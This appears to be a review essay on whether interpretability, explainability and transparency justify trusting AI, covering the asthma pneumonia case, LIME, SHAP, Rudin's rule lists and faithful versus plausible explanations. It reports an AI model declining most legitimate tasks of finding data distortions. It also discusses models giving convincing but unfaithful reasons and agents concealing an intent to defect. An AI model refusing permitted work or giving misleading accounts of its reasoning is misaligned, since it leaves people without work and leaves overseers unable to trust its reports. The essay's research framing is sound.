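# Interpretability, explainability and transparency of AI systems as grounds for human trust and cooperation

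## Why it is hard to know when to rely on an AI system

Researchers, companies and regulators have proposed interpretability, explainability and transparency as grounds for trusting artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model produces its outputs. Explainability is the capacity to give understandable reasons for those outputs, often through a separate method applied afterwards. Transparency is the availability of information about a system, such as its workings, data, tests, limits or makers. All three respond to the same problem, which is that people act on the outputs of systems whose workings they cannot follow, and a good record so far does not settle whether they should rely on the next output.

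### Models, weights and opacity

A model is a computer program that turns an input into an output, such as a patient's records into a risk score or a question into an answer. Most current models are neural networks, which Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe as layers of connected units loosely inspired by brain cells. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple fixed function to the next layer. A training program sets the weights, rather than a person writing them by hand. It repeatedly runs the network on examples, compares its outputs with the right answers and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, so the weights hold what the network has learned from the examples.

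A very small network makes this concrete. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain to predict who would die within a month. The smallest took in 11 facts about a patient and had eight units in its middle layer, each computing

*h* = tanh(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₁*x*₁₁)

where the *x*'s are the facts, *b* and the *w*'s are numbers that training sets, and tanh is a curve that squeezes any total into the range between −1 and 1. A last weighted sum of the eight *h*'s gives the risk score. That makes 105 weights in all, counting the offsets.

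The whole list of weights would fit on half a page, but a doctor could not tell from it why a particular patient scored high. A weight means something only in combination with the others. Liu and Yang reordered the middle units of two such networks and reversed the signs of all the weights into and out of half of those units. This changed every number in the list but left the predictions exactly the same, because a unit contributes what it did before when its incoming and outgoing signs all flip.

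General-purpose models have billions or trillions of weights and spread information across many units. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output. The techniques for trying require major simplifying assumptions. People call such systems black boxes, even though anyone can inspect every weight when a developer publishes them. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes why a network gives a particular prediction from how training brought the network to its present state. Both remain obscure even when the weights are public, and the second can puzzle even designers who had full access to the training process. Research on the computations inside language models has made some progress, but according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), its explanations are partial and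 cover simpler processes than the high-level abilities that make these models impressive.

Since November 2026, AI models have been able to read a few weights, which qualifies the claim that nobody can. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network and no tools, and it correctly identified the game as Breakout. Astra also removed a 0.8-billion-parameter language model's tendency to get stuck in loops by changing 0.016% of its weights. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, replied that the game network's inputs came with labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". Three lines of code can turn a game network's first layer into a heat map, and a person could recognise several of the games from these maps too.

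In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) removed such labels, giving Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters but not the names of the classes. Claude's arithmetic was accurate, but some of the meanings it attached to the numbers were wrong. In one network, it found that the ten outputs fell into a group of four and a group of six, matching the vehicle and animal classes in a well-known collection of training images. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs, Claude still found the split, but every pair of classes it then named was wrong. It also mistook a nearly perfect classifier of satellite photographs for one trained on pictures of animals. These were mostly single runs of one model, so they show that such errors can happen but not how often.

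Liu and Yang tried to separate the effect of reading a network's weights from the effect of running calculations with them. They planted a known relationship in each network and asked Astra to find it. Given only the raw weights, Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights, but at 3,457 weights it found an interaction between two laboratory values in only one of three runs. With a tool for running calculations, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It did just as well when the tool hid the weights and returned only the network's predictions. Testing the network on many chosen inputs is what helped, and that is closer to experiment than to reading. A model with a billion weights is about 26,000 times the size of the largest network they used.

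### Language models and reasoning traces

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to produce text. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, which helps them solve harder problems. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the effect of a trace with a riddle about something that is "dark as night in the morning light", lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a trace answered that it was a sugar cube and justified this line by line, explaining that a sugar cube is white but appears dark once it is in coffee. A model with a trace considered pencils, coffee beans and candles, compared them with the clues and settled on a coffee bean.

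As the sugar cube example shows, fluent reasons are a poor guide to whether an answer is right. A reasoning trace seems to offer more because a reader can see alternatives raised and rejected, but the text may not accurately record what produced the answer.

### The pneumonia case

The best-known example of what a look inside a model can reveal is much older than language models. In the mid-1990s a project involving several institutions set out to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, tell the story. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of patients, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older statistical method that gives each fact about a patient a single weight.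 (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. Guessing gets 0.5.)

The project also trained a less accurate model made of if-then rules that people could read. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls taking this rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. They considered asthma a serious danger for someone with pneumonia, but after thinking it over they said the pattern in the data was probably real. Asthmatics pay attention to their breathing and seek care sooner, and hospitals tended to admit them at once, often straight to intensive care. The treatment was so effective that their risk of dying fell below that of pneumonia patients in general.

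The rule described the records accurately, but using it to decide which patients to send home would have been dangerous, because asthmatics would have lost the treatment that had made them look safe.

Researchers could not have detected this problem from an accuracy score. They measure accuracy on patients whose records they kept out of training, but those patients had received the same kind of care. The asthmatics among them had also gone to intensive care and tended to survive, so rating them as low-risk improved the model's score.

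The team assumed that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew several ways to correct it. They decided not to use the network because it might have learned other patterns like this that they didn't know about. For example, if pregnant women also received especially aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy protects against death from pneumonia, and nobody would have noticed. The team used logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern as well, but as a single weight whose sign the team could change.

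That caution had a drawback, because a less accurate model misjudges some patients whom a more accurate one would have judged correctly. The neural network never went to a clinical trial, so nobody knows which choice would have led to more deaths.

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, using a type of model that tries to avoid the choice. It computes

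risk score = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + … + *g*(age, cancer) + …

with one curve for each of 46 facts about the patient and a further term for each of ten pairs of facts. A doctor can look at any curve by itself, redraw it or delete it. The model's AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method that averages many decision trees and is hard to read. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, and wanted it investigated before anyone used the model.

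In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) attribute the problem to data that did not record the treatment that came with asthma. Any learning method would therefore use asthma as a proxy for it. They suggest that adding a fact such as a recent visit to a lung specialist might correct the model. Caruana instead emphasizes the model's purpose, which cannot be determined from the model itself. In Caruana's example, an insurer setting aside money for future care would want to keep the asthma pattern because it makes the forecast of deaths more accurate, while a hospital deciding on admissions would want to remove it.

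The asthma case only partly supports the argument for looking inside AI systems. The rule stood out because it contradicted what every doctor knew, so a harmful pattern that agreed with medical expectation could have passed the same inspection. Nobody found the rule in the neural network either, and it is only an inference, though a fairly safe one, that the network had learned it.

Liu and Yang found a related problem in a modern version of the case. They trained a network on simulated records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen when families take dying patients home. With its calculation tool, Astra found the affected group in all six runs. Without the tool, and with only a one-line general instruction, it declined 17 of 21 tasks that involved finding or repairing such distortions. It declined partly on the grounds that a group's predicted risk is too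 low only relative to some view of what it should be, such as the one the doctors supplied in the 1990s. Liu and Yang accept this point as mathematics.

### Trust and reliance

The pneumonia team had to decide whether to rely on a system, which means acting on its output. Trust, by contrast, is an attitude. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) quotes a widely cited definition by Lee and See, which describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. People can have either without the other. Some say they trust a system but never use it. In a cross-cultural study that the paper reviews, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

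A system's trustworthiness consists of the characteristics, such as competence, that make it worthy of trust. Users have to infer it from what they can see, so they may trust a system too much or too little. Trust is warranted when the system's actual trustworthiness causes it. Some philosophers object to describing AI systems in terms of trust at all, because they think real trust presupposes good will or commitment on the other side, and that people can only rely on an AI system as they rely on a chair. Even if they are right, relying on an AI system can still turn out well or badly.

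Overreliance is following an AI's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting the advice when it is right. A doctor overrelies by sending an asthmatic patient home because of a mistakenly low risk score, and underrelies by dismissing a correct warning about a patient with a very high fever. People can easily avoid one of these mistakes by accepting every output or ignoring every output, but this leaves them exposed to the other. Merely raising people's confidence in a system will therefore tend to reduce underreliance but increase overreliance. To reduce both, people need a way to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

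### Two senses of cooperation

Cooperation with AI most often means working on a shared task. In *Harnessing Explanations to Bridge AI and Humans*, Lai, Carton and Tan (2020) describe the ideal as a hybrid system in which a person and a model perform better together than either would alone. Explanations are meant to make this possible. The hypothesis is that people who can examine the logic behind a prediction will recognise when it is unfair, nonsensical or otherwise unreliable, and will overrule it in those cases and no others. By 2020, many studies had failed to support this hypothesis.

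In game theory and moral philosophy, the word often has the more demanding sense of keeping an agreement even when one would gain by breaking it. The trust game, an experiment from economics, isolates this. One player sends some money to another, who then decides how much to send back. In the common version, the experimenter triples the money sent, so $10 becomes $30. If the second player returns $15, both end up better off than if the first had sent nothing, but the second player does best by keeping it all. Researchers have put AI systems in the second player's position. Everett and colleagues point out that an AI system is unlikely to value money as people do, so the amount it returns may be weak evidence of whether it would keep an agreement when that meant giving up something it valued.

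A partner in a shared task may make mistakes. An agreement adds the risk that the other party will choose to defect even if it has made no mistake. To guard against defection, a person needs to know what the other party's decision depends on, but a party that intends to defect has an incentive to give a reassuring account of it.

This leaves three questions. What are interpretability, explainability and transparency each supposed to provide, and to whom? Do explanations help people follow AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong? And does cooperation, particularly keeping an agreement, require reasoning that others can check, or is a convincing account enough?

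## Interpretability, explainability and transparency told apart

Researchers use "interpretability", "explainability" and "transparency" in conflicting ways, so two researchers who both call a model interpretable may mean different things. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) compares definitions from 16 papers. It lists six works that treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms and eight that separate them, and it places one influential paper, by Lipton, in both groups.

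Authors who separate the words also disagree about how they differ. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, call interpretability a passive characteristic of a model and explainability an active one, which covers anything the model does to clarify its workings. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, uses "explanation" for a description of the mechanism and "interpretation" for what an output means to the person who has to act on it. In his example, when a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*,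 uses "interpretability" for the mechanism and "transparency" for the way people design, test and govern a system.

| | Interpretability | Explainability | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | How far a model makes sense to a human observer | The details and reasons a model gives to make its functioning clear to a given audience | A model is understandable by itself |
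| Broniatowski | Whether users can see what an output means for their goals | An accurate description of the mechanism that led to an output | – |
| Mittelstadt | Whether people can understand how a model works or how it produced an output | The many ways of passing on information about a model to different people | How people designed, tested and govern the system |

From here on, as at the outset, interpretability means understanding the model itself, explainability means giving reasons for its outputs, and transparency means making information available. That information may concern either the system's workings or its data, tests, limits and makers, so each use of "transparency" has to specify which.

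Interpretability, in this usage, depends on the person as well as the model, so a statistician may be able to interpret a risk score that baffles a patient. Explainability does not guarantee that the stated reasons for an output are true.

### Lipton's division

The most widely used taxonomy of the field comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Lipton separates understanding how a model works from extracting other useful information from it afterwards. He calls the first transparency, which corresponds to interpretability as used above, and divides it into three properties.

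*Simulatability* applies to the whole model and means that a person could take the inputs and parameters and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. A list of three if-then rules easily meets this standard. The additive pneumonia model from the previous section, with its 46 curves and ten paired terms, would be hard to work through this way.

*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning a person can grasp. For example, a branch of a decision tree might collect all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. The pneumonia model is largely decomposable, because a doctor can read the asthma term without reading the rest. But Lipton warns that such readings are fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age,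 infancy or weak immunity.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training process. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even on new data. Deep neural networks have no such guarantee. This property matters to an engineer whose system will retrain itself on new data, but it is of little use to a doctor who wants to know about one patient.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are inherently interpretable. A linear model with thousands of heavily processed inputs may be harder to follow than a small neural network with raw inputs.

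Everything else falls under post-hoc explanation. It includes reasons written in words, pictures of what a network responds to, descriptions of what affects a model's output near a particular input, and examples (this tumour looks malignant because it resembles these others). It appeals to developers because they can keep their most accurate model and explain it later. Lipton points out that people are interpretable only in this way, since we may decide by one process and explain our decisions by another. He does not find this reassuring, because admissions officers have attributed their choices to applicants' "leadership" or "originality" when the real basis was race or gender. A developer who optimizes explanations to satisfy users could end up with a machine that does the same.

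### Information about a system and its makers

Someone can also know a lot about a system without knowing anything about its mechanism. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2021), in *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*, use the philosopher Walmsley's distinction between functional and outward transparency. Functional transparency concerns a system's inner workings. Outward transparency concerns its relation to people outside it: why the developers built it, what design choices they made, and what it can and cannot do.

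The Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, two British bodies cited by Mittelstadt, list six things that an explanation of an AI system might cover. Only one is the rationale for a decision. The others are who is responsible for the system, what data went into it, and what its developers did about fairness, about safety and performance, and about its effects on society.

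Information about a system, such as where its training data came from, can sometimes reveal problems that people expect to find by inspecting the model. The pneumonia team found the asthma problem by reading a rule. But a careful doctor might have had the same worry without seeing the model, if told that the training records came from patients whom hospitals had already treated, some far more aggressively than others.

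### How LIME and SHAP assign credit

The best-known post-hoc methods are feature attributions, which give each input a share of the credit for an output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which treats the model as a sealed box and learns about it by experiment. To explain why a classifier assigned a message to a category, it proceeds as follows:

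1. It makes many altered copies of the message, each with a random selection of words removed. (With a photograph, it greys out patches.)
2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the outputs.
3. It gives each copy a weight according to how closely it resembles the original.
4. It fits a simple weighted sum, using only a handful of words, that reproduces the recorded outputs as well as possible, with the closest copies counting most.
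5. It shows the user the words in that sum and their weights.

If *f*(*z*) is the classifier's output on a copy *z*, and *g*(*z*) is the output of the simple sum, then LIME looks for the *g* that minimizes

Σ exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / *σ*²) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

where *D* is the distance between the copy and the original message *x*, and *σ* sets how quickly a copy's influence fades with distance.

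Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of the messages it had not been trained on. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. As with asthma, the accuracy score was good because the test data had the same quirk as the training data. Here, though, a post-hoc method exposed the problem in a model too complex to read directly.

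LIME can explain a prediction only in terms of the features it starts with. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", for example, no selection of image patches will show that colour was the reason. And if a simple sum cannot approximate the model's behaviour even near the original input, there may be no faithful explanation of this form, though LIME can measure how badly its sum fits.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts from a base value, which is the prediction when none of the inputs are known. It then reveals the inputs one at a time and credits each with the change it makes. Since the change can depend on which inputs came earlier, SHAP averages over every possible order. For input *i* out of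 a set *F*, the credit is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] · [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of other inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only way of adding up credits that satisfies three conditions. The credits and the base value must sum to the model's output, an absent input must get no credit, and an input's credit must not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. LIME's usual settings break at least one of these conditions. Exact calculation takes a very long time with many inputs, so programs usually estimate the credits from samples.

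### Two rules with one explanation

Even an exact attribution leaves out a great deal. For example, two models might each have two on/off inputs, A and B. Both inputs are on, and the baseline is both off. One model outputs 1 when A *and* B are on, and the other when A *or* B is on.

| | Neither on | Only A on | Only B on | Both on | Credit to A if revealed first | Credit to A if revealed second | Average credit to A |
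|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A or B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

By symmetry, B also gets 0.5 in both cases. The two explanations are identical, including the base value of 0, but the rules behave differently when one input is removed. Suppose an output of 1 means a bank refuses a loan, A is high debt and B is a recent missed payment. If an applicant with both pays off the debt, the bank grants the loan under "A and B" but still refuses it under "A or B". An applicant who learns only that the debt and the missed payment counted equally cannot tell which rule the bank uses.

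The tie depends on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the treatment of absent inputs as often the most consequential modelling choice in such methods. Instead of setting an absent input to off, SHAP can average over a population in which each input is on half the time, independently of the other. Each input then gets a credit of 0.375 for "A and B" and 0.125 for "A or B", with base values of 0.25 and 0.75 respectively. The user can now tell the two rules apart, provided they know the baseline.

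No choice of baseline removes the problem in general. A model with 20 on-off inputs assigns an output to each of 1,048,576 possible combinations, while the explanation consists of 21 numbers, so many different models must share any given explanation. The applicant wanted to know what would happen if one of the inputs changed, but the explanation, though it can be entirely accurate, only shows how much each input contributed.

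A counterfactual explanation directly states what change would have reversed a bank's decision, such as "With $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified." But several changes might each reverse the decision, and the bank does not know which one the applicant would find easiest.

### Rudin's case for models that people can read

That objection to counterfactuals comes from Rudin (2018), whose *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* is the best-known attack on post-hoc explanation. She argues that developers should build models that are interpretable from the start where decisions seriously affect people's lives, as in medicine, bail and parole.

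Her central argument is that any explanation of a black box simpler than the model itself must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that reproduced the model's calculations perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation disagrees with the model in a tenth of cases, a user who does not know which tenth cannot rely on it for the case at hand, or use it as grounds for relying on the model.

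Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, measured such errors by applying LIME and a version of SHAP to an interpretable model whose true ranking of inputs they could calculate. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true ranking, SHAP's ranking reached 0.87 with 500 samples. LIME's ranking stayed at about 0.63 regardless of the number of samples.

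Rudin's argument is stronger against explanations meant to represent the whole model than against narrower claims. For example, the newsgroup classifier did rely on the word "Posting", and that finding was enough to show that nobody should use the classifier, even though most of the model remained unexplained.

Rudin also has practical objections, and her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. According to Rudin, the score does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and some judges may not know this and so cannot tell what to add from their own knowledge of the case. The score also requires more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

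In its place she offers a model that a computer found by searching for the best short list of rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20, or
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- anyone with more than three prior offences,

and otherwise predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County in Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can check it by hand. Rudin suspects that such models are less common than they could be partly because no company can charge for each use of three lines of text.

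She proposes forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### The trade-off with accuracy

Both proposals depend on how much accuracy a model loses by being interpretable. Lundberg and Lee assumed that the most accurate models on large datasets are often hard even for experts to interpret. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also accept that there is a trade-off. Rudin calls it a myth that a trade-off is *necessary*, especially for tabular data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. In her own work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1%, and reading the results to find and fix mistakes in the data brought much larger gains.

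She also gives a reason to expect that good interpretable models exist. Many models with different inner workings usually fit a finite set of data almost equally well. She calls this collection of models a Rashomon set, and the larger and more varied it is, the more likely it is to include one that people can understand. By this argument, such a model probably exists when the set is large, but finding it can be computationally hard.

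Most recent tests use the explainable boosting machine. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes it as a modern form of additive model, the type Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia.

The results on heart disease support Rudin. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared how well ten kinds of model could identify people who had had a heart attack from the survey answers of 442,067 Americans. The boosting machine reached an AUC of 0.843, and the best opaque model, a large network pre-trained for tabular data, reached 0.844. The boosting machine scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the network took 19 minutes. The choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model. Removing two inputs that people mostly learn after a heart problem has been found, such as a diagnosis of angina, lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05. But this was an easy test for interpretable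 models. Plain logistic regression came within 0.004 of the best model's AUC, so the data held little that a complex model could exploit.

Across a wider range of tasks, the explainable boosting machine performs worse than the best model. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods by Elo rating, as in chess, using a collection of 51 hand-picked datasets that *Position* (2026) describes. The boosting machine was rated 1292 and the best model, a neural network, 1569, so on the usual Elo scale the network would win about five comparisons out of six. These ratings don't measure how much better the network is in each comparison. On average, the best method for each dataset had an error 14.4% lower than the boosting machine's and 6.4% lower than the top-rated network's. For a yes-or-no task on which the boosting machine had an AUC of 0.85, an error 14.4% lower would mean an AUC of about 0.87.

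Opaque models have improved since. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces a November 2026 version of the ranking, in which a model called Kumo-Tabular had an average rank of 6.2 among 99 methods. The gap may therefore be wider now than in 2025.

The performance lost by using an interpretable model also depends on how simple that model has to be. *XNNTab* (2025) compared six methods on seven datasets, scoring each from 0 to 1. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.36, the best opaque model 0.97, and a new kind of interpretable neural network 0.96. On another, logistic regression scored 0.48, the best opaque model 0.94, and the new network 0.88. A study that used logistic regression as its only interpretable model would have found a large trade-off on these two datasets, mostly because of that choice.

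Part of the trade-off reappears among interpretable models. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) built a compact model with a cap on the number of parts a person would have to inspect. Across 40 datasets, 16 of them artificial, its mean AUC was within 0.014 of the best tree-based black boxes, with 14 to 28 times fewer parts. The explainable boosting machine was slightly more accurate, but its lookup tables were much larger. In Lipton's terms, it gains accuracy and remains decomposable, but becomes harder to simulate. Compactness also adds computing time. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that models built to be as sparse as possible took significantly longer to train.

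For data in tables, choosing a good interpretable model often means losing only a little accuracy, and sometimes none. Whether a loss is worth accepting depends on what people do with their access to the model's workings. In the heart study, a single cut-off score for everyone caught 89% of the men's heart attacks but only 75% of the women's. Bin Tareaf and colleagues could see in the boosting machine that sex affected the score partly through its combinations with age, general health and smoking, and they edited the model to cut the average gap from 13 percentage points to one. Setting separate cut-offs for men and women did the same for an opaque model, so interpretability showed where the disparity came from but was not needed to reduce it.

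Lipton's worry is more general. Doctors may trust a readable model sooner, but if insisting on one means giving up better predictions, patients are worse off for the sake of their doctors' comfort. Rudin's weaker proposal would at least quantify the loss in accuracy in each case.

Neither proposal applies to much beyond tabular data. Rudin does describe image classifiers that compare parts of a photograph with parts of stored examples, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow, and that are roughly as accurate as the networks they are based on. But no rule list or additive model can do what a general-purpose language model does, so a ban that applies only where an equally good interpretable model exists would not cover such a language model.

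### Four hard cases

Nobody can hold a decision tree with a thousand nodes in mind, so the tree as a whole is not simulatable, even though it consists of plain questions. A single prediction is easier to follow, since it takes only about nine questions in a balanced tree of that size. Lipton allows simulatability to be measured either by the size of the model or by the work needed for one prediction. Similarly, Rudin points out that when a lender's model contains hundreds of grounds for refusal, a rejected applicant needs to see only one that applies. But an applicant or patient cannot easily see a pattern across the whole tree. If asthma lowered the risk in forty different branches, a doctor following one patient's path would see it once and might not consider it important.

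A neural network with published weights is transparent but still not interpretable, and Mittelstadt counts it as a black box. COMPAS is the reverse, because its formula is a trade secret but Rudin thinks people could understand it if they saw it. A court could order the company to disclose the formula, but disclosing a network's billion weights doesn't make them comprehensible. Publishing the weights does let outsiders experiment on the network without asking its maker, which they can't do with COMPAS.

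A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, tests and known failures. A candid card for an opaque model provides outward transparency but no interpretability. A hospital may learn from it that the model does badly on patients over 80, which could be more useful than any account of the model's inner layers, but the card doesn't explain why a particular patient received a given score. Because the developer writes the card, its value also depends on whether anyone else can check it.

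A chatbot that gives reasons when asked is explainable in the sense used here, but that doesn't make it interpretable, because the reasons are output from the same opaque network. Lipton discusses a similar, earlier system, in which a second model described a game-playing program's strategy in words. The developers had trained the second model to reproduce explanations from human players, so its explanations could sound right even if they didn't describe what the program was doing. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues associate explainability with an accurate proxy for the decision-maker, and by that definition a chatbot that invents its reasons would not count as explainable. It still counts under the looser, more common usage, so calling a chatbot explainable is not evidence that its reasons are true.

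## Plausible explanations and faithful ones

A chatbot's stated reasons can convince a reader even if they played no part in producing its answer. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately describes the process that produced the output. It can have either property without the other. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers should define and test the two separately, because many papers had confused them.

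Rudin's short list of rules for predicting arrests gives explanations that are both plausible and faithful. If the list predicts that a woman with five prior offences will be arrested again, the reason is that she has more than three. This reason makes sense to most people, and it fully describes how the list reached its prediction.

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, imagine an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. A language model trained on old medical records predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy, and its explanation cites white blood cell count and serotonin level. The doctor finds this explanation sensible and accepts the prediction, but the model relied on the number of days since the patient's last visit and the weekday of the appointment.

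Faithful but implausible explanations can come from systems that first select a few words of a text and then classify the text from those words alone. Researchers counted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the second step receives nothing else. But the first step could decide the class and pass it on in code, for example by selecting commas for one class and full stops for another. To check whether such codes were possible, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the selected words. For one system that judged film reviews, this classifier was right 69% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. The system's design allowed it to use such a code, though this result doesn't prove that it did.

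An example of the last combination comes from a fictional system that Jacovi and Goldberg describe. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlighted punctuation is neither plausible nor faithful, but people would make better decisions with this system because they would distrust the answers where punctuation was highlighted. An experiment in which explanations improve people's decisions is therefore not evidence that the explanations are faithful.

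### Why a convincing but false explanation may be the worst case

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the explanation has legal consequences. A judge given no explanation knows that the reasons are missing, and one given a bizarre explanation might ask questions, but a judge given a convincing false explanation has no reason to look further.

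Developers can create such explanations without meaning to. In another of Jacovi and Goldberg's examples, a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. A model wrongly classifies the review as negative because it has learned to associate the word "Iran" with negative reviews. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reverse the result. If the developers trained the model to highlight the words that people would highlight, it will mark "disappointed", and the reader will see an innocent mistake instead of a prejudice. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue, because the reader wants to understand the decision but the explanation serves to justify it.

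According to Agarwal and colleagues, language models are especially prone to giving plausible explanations that aren't faithful. The models learn from text that people wrote, and developers then train them further on ratings from people who prefer coherent answers. Neither stage checks whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that led to its answer.

Some users don't need a faithful explanation. A student who asks for the value of 5! (five factorial) learns more from 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 than from being told that the model had memorised the answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, suggest treating language models' explanations of their own answers as arguments for a person to evaluate. For instance, a model might list the clinical evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. This works when the reasons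 concern the patient or the arithmetic, which the reader can check, but it doesn't help the judge, who can't tell from the defendant's file whether race affected the prediction.

### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be strictly faithful. They agree with Rudin that an explanation simpler than the model must fail on some inputs, but don't share her conclusion that developers should avoid black boxes in high-stakes decisions. Because researchers can always find counterexamples, Jacovi and Goldberg want them to stop publishing these and to measure instead how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions.

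They also want researchers to apply the same tests to models that are supposedly interpretable by design. Many language models compute attention weights, which set how much each word influences the processing of the others. Some researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

Measuring faithfulness is difficult because researchers usually have no true explanation to compare with. A hospital can check a predicted death against what happened to the patient, but checking an explanation this way requires already knowing how the model reached its output, which researchers know only for very simple models. Asking people to rate explanations doesn't solve the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility.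 Researchers instead test for things that should be true if an explanation is faithful.

### Changing the input

If an explanation names the words that mattered most, deleting those words should change the output. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when researchers remove the top-ranked words, and sufficiency measures how close it stays to the original when they keep only those words. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes similar tests of whether removing the most relevant words flips the decision.

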